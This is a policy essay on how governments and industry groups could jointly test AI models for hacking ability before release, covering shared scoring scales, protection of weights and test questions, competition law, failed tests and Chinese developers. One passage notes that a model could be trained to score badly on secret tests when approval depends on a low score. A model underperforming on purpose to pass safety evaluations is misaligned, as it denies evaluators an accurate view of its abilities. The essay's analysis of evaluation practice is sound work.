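Cooperation between allies proved fragile in September 2026. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. An official said the government wanted to make sure American systems were secure first. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from AISI, so for a time British testers had easier access to new Chinese open models than to one of the best American closed ones.

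*UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) summarises press reports that the administration reversed its position within weeks, after lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) had already criticised Washington's volatile approach in July for undermining global safety and governance.

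Governments could shorten the review by testing at the same time. If two governments each need 30 days, the review takes 30 days instead of the 60 it would take if one had to wait for the other. Chinese developers have recently left about two weeks between launching a service and publishing the weights, so even a 30-day review would be a big change for them.

### A common scale

One attempt to standardise tests is the Appia Foundation, which the Linux Foundation launched in June 2026 and hosts (Linux Foundation, 2026). It is meant to provide testing criteria and evaluation guidelines for AI models and systems. These would help auditors check models consistently, but would not by themselves determine how much hacking ability is too much.

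The Forum suggests first using a compute threshold to decide which models need attention, then comparing each of those with a reference model to see whether it is materially more capable. This would avoid running expensive tests on every small release. But the compute threshold would have to be low enough to catch efficient open models, and the reference model should stay the same from year to year so that the limit doesn't rise as frontier models improve.

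Testers don't all have to use the same tasks. UK AISI and CAISI combine results from several benchmarks with a method inspired by item response theory, which examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model an ability score. On their scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten. In the simplest version of such a scale, where tasks have a difficulty score too,

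p / (1 − p) = 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400)

where p is the chance that the model solves the task. If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. A model 200 points stronger would solve the task about 76% of the time, and one 400 points stronger about 91%. Governments could therefore agree on a fixed score, such as that of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, and add harder tasks later without moving the threshold.

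The method works only if the testers share enough tasks or have tested enough of the same models. It also treats hacking as a single ability. A model might be poor at writing exploits but good at moving through a company's network, so separate thresholds for the two would be safer.

### Who holds the weights and the test questions

Testing before release requires giving someone outside the company access to a model that is still secret. CAISI says developers frequently give it versions with reduced or removed safeguards, and its May 2026 agreements allow testing in classified environments. These arrangements are a workable precedent for one government. An alliance would involve more testers, and every extra copy of the model would increase the risk of theft.

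Butcher reports that Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist at AISI, doubts that even the leading companies could stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If five institutions each had an independent 2% chance of having a copy stolen, the chance of at least one theft would be nearly 10%. Testers can reduce this risk by working on the developer's machines, but they then depend on how the developer has set up its service, a dependence that limited the tests of Kimi K3. Worst-case fine-tuning also requires much deeper access than asking the model questions.

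Testers have to protect the weights of every model, even though the developer plans to publish them, because they won't know which models will fail until they have finished. If a model would have passed, a leak during testing only means losing a few weeks of preparation, but if it would have failed, the leak makes public the weights that the test was meant to keep from being released.

The test questions also need protection, because a developer that knows them can train its model to do well on them, or to do badly if permission depends on a low score. The American government has gone furthest towards secrecy, with the classified threshold described in RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*. Secrecy protects the tests but prevents outsiders from judging them.

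The Kimi K3 assessment is a better precedent. It combined a public benchmark with private tests, and the institutes published the scores and described their methods. Testers could also publish old tasks once models had become too good at them. Meserole told Congress that many public cyber benchmarks were nearly saturated, so an alliance would have to keep writing new tasks anyway and would lose little by releasing the old ones.

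### Competition law and the bill

Competition law, called antitrust law in the United States, restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they sell. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agreed among themselves to hold back a class of models, customers might reasonably call it a cartel, even if the safety argument was good. Even sharing test results could reveal commercial plans.

Meserole asked for clear guidance on what security information companies may share under antitrust and export-control law, and on when the public could obtain information that companies had voluntarily given the government. He did not propose an exemption, and guidance might be enough for an alliance that only shared test methods. It would be safer for an independent tester to report each company's results only to that company before release, and for each company or a government to decide how to respond. The law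 is probably less of an obstacle to rivals using the same test than to rivals agreeing on a release date.

Neither Nvidia's launch statement nor Meserole's testimony includes a plan to pay for testing small developers' models. The shared simulators and testing tools that Nvidia calls for would reduce these developers' costs, since each company would no longer have to build its own simulated network for models to attack. Running the tests is also fairly cheap, at about $42 for each of AISI's successful runs with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Skilled staff and worst-case fine-tuning are the main expenses. For the fine-tuning, OpenAI assumed an attacker with at least $1 million of computing. At that price, $10 million would buy the computing for about ten models.

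Large developers have shown they will pay into a common fund for security. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI for the security of open-source software. But the grants protect software these companies use themselves. They have less reason to help a competitor get its model approved, so governments would probably have to cover much of the cost of testing. Otherwise, a testing requirement would favour the companies that could afford their own laboratories.

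### What happens after a failed test

Neither the Alliance's launch statement nor its account of SAFE includes a procedure for models that fail a test before release. The Forum's report treats thresholds as points at which a developer adds safeguards or restricts a model, but each company decides for itself when to do so. Added safeguards work poorly for open-weight models because users can remove them.

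The nearest practical precedent is the limited release of new OpenAI and Anthropic models in June 2026. *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that OpenAI accepted the restriction as a temporary step but said it should not become the long-term default. A developer of open-weight models could do something similar by offering a hosted version and withholding the weights. Tse and colleagues' framework suspends publication for models in its red zone, but it lacks an outside body with the power to enforce the suspension.

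An alliance would also have to agree on what counts as failing. Suppose a model fails if it completes a simulated attack at least once in ten attempts, and it has a 10% chance of succeeding on each attempt. It would fail the test about 65% of the time, and two institutes running the same test on it would reach opposite verdicts about 45% of the time by chance alone.

If a developer could take the same model to five institutes and needed only one pass, it would get one about 88% of the time, which would reward developers for shopping around. To prevent this, developers should register every test in advance, and the institutes should pool all the runs before they reach a verdict. Pooling would also give a much better estimate of the model's ability than any one institute could produce alone.

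A failed test should also lead to some work on defence. If testers find that a model can reliably exploit a certain kind of flaw, software maintainers need to know, because another developer may soon publish a similar model without consulting anyone. The warnings could go through Akrites, an existing Linux Foundation project whose members include Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia. Akrites does not test models, but it has a shared response team and a confidential process for fixing flaws in important open-source software.

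### Bringing in Chinese developers

Any alliance that leaves out Chinese companies will miss most of the leading open models. The Forum has no Chinese members. Nvidia's list of partners in the Alliance includes the computer maker Lenovo but not Moonshot, Zhipu, DeepSeek or Alibaba. Zhipu's absence is strange because it built GLM-5.2, and Hugging Face's use of that model is the Alliance's favourite example.

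The Forum would be an awkward host for tests of foreign models. Meserole warned Congress that foreign rivals could copy American models' abilities through distillation, and that state-linked hackers could then use those abilities against the United States. Even if he is right, companies described this way are unlikely to hand over their unreleased weights. Secret NSA tests would appeal to them even less. American testers might also face export-control problems if they shared hacking tasks with a Chinese laboratory.

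The Kimi K3 assessment suggests a more modest first step. The institutes tested a hosted model, so Moonshot did not have to send its weights abroad. A Chinese developer could give AISI the same access two or three weeks before each release, while a Chinese institute ran the same tests in China. Zhipu seems a plausible first participant, since it has already delayed a release for security checks and helped write a framework that recommends outside testing.

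Britain has made the broadest diplomatic proposal. Butcher reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham promised to use the country's G20 presidency in 2027 to seek common international safety standards. China and the United States both belong to the G20, whereas China was not a founding member of the network of institutes. But President Trump has argued that American developers should largely police themselves, and China would not accept a standard that bound only Chinese companies. A narrow agreement to run the same hacking tests before publishing weights might be easier to reach than an agreement on general standards for AI.

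### Whose market an alliance would protect

Critics suspect both camps of citing security to protect their business, with some reason in each case. Nvidia, which profits when people run open models, led a coalition that asked policymakers to treat open models as "defensive assets, not liabilities". John Strand, who owns a security company, told Muncaster that many of the new AI security initiatives were trying to set industry standards before governments passed laws.

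Moving the Alliance to the Linux Foundation only partly answers this. The Foundation can stop Nvidia from controlling the work, and SAFE's draft says that no single vendor or part of the industry should control its findings. But the Foundation also has a position in the debate. On the day the Alliance began, the Foundation published *Open Models and Open Weights Are Foundational to Secure AI* (2026). It may be a good host for shared tools, but it would be the wrong body to decide whether a particular model's weights are too dangerous to publish.

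Companies that keep their weights closed have an equally obvious interest in compulsory testing, since it would hurt smaller rivals more. Meserole also advised policymakers to build on existing channels for sharing information instead of creating new ones, and the Forum, with its six large members, runs one of those channels. He made the good practical argument that trusted relationships work faster than new institutions. But following his advice would exclude a new developer of open models from companies' discussions of the most serious threats.

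Amazon and Microsoft belong to both groups, and the mandatory testing Amodei calls for would cover Anthropic's own models. It is therefore hard to describe the groups simply as two cartels.

The Alliance's position is harder to defend at present. Its members argue that open models can be published responsibly, and several of them publish such models, but they have not jointly agreed to testing, the one precaution that has to be taken before the weights are released. Amazon, Mistral and Reflection could change that by giving AISI or CAISI a few weeks with each new frontier model before release and publishing the results. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI could make their case more convincing by accepting the same fixed hacking threshold for closed models and helping to pay for testing models from much smaller developers.
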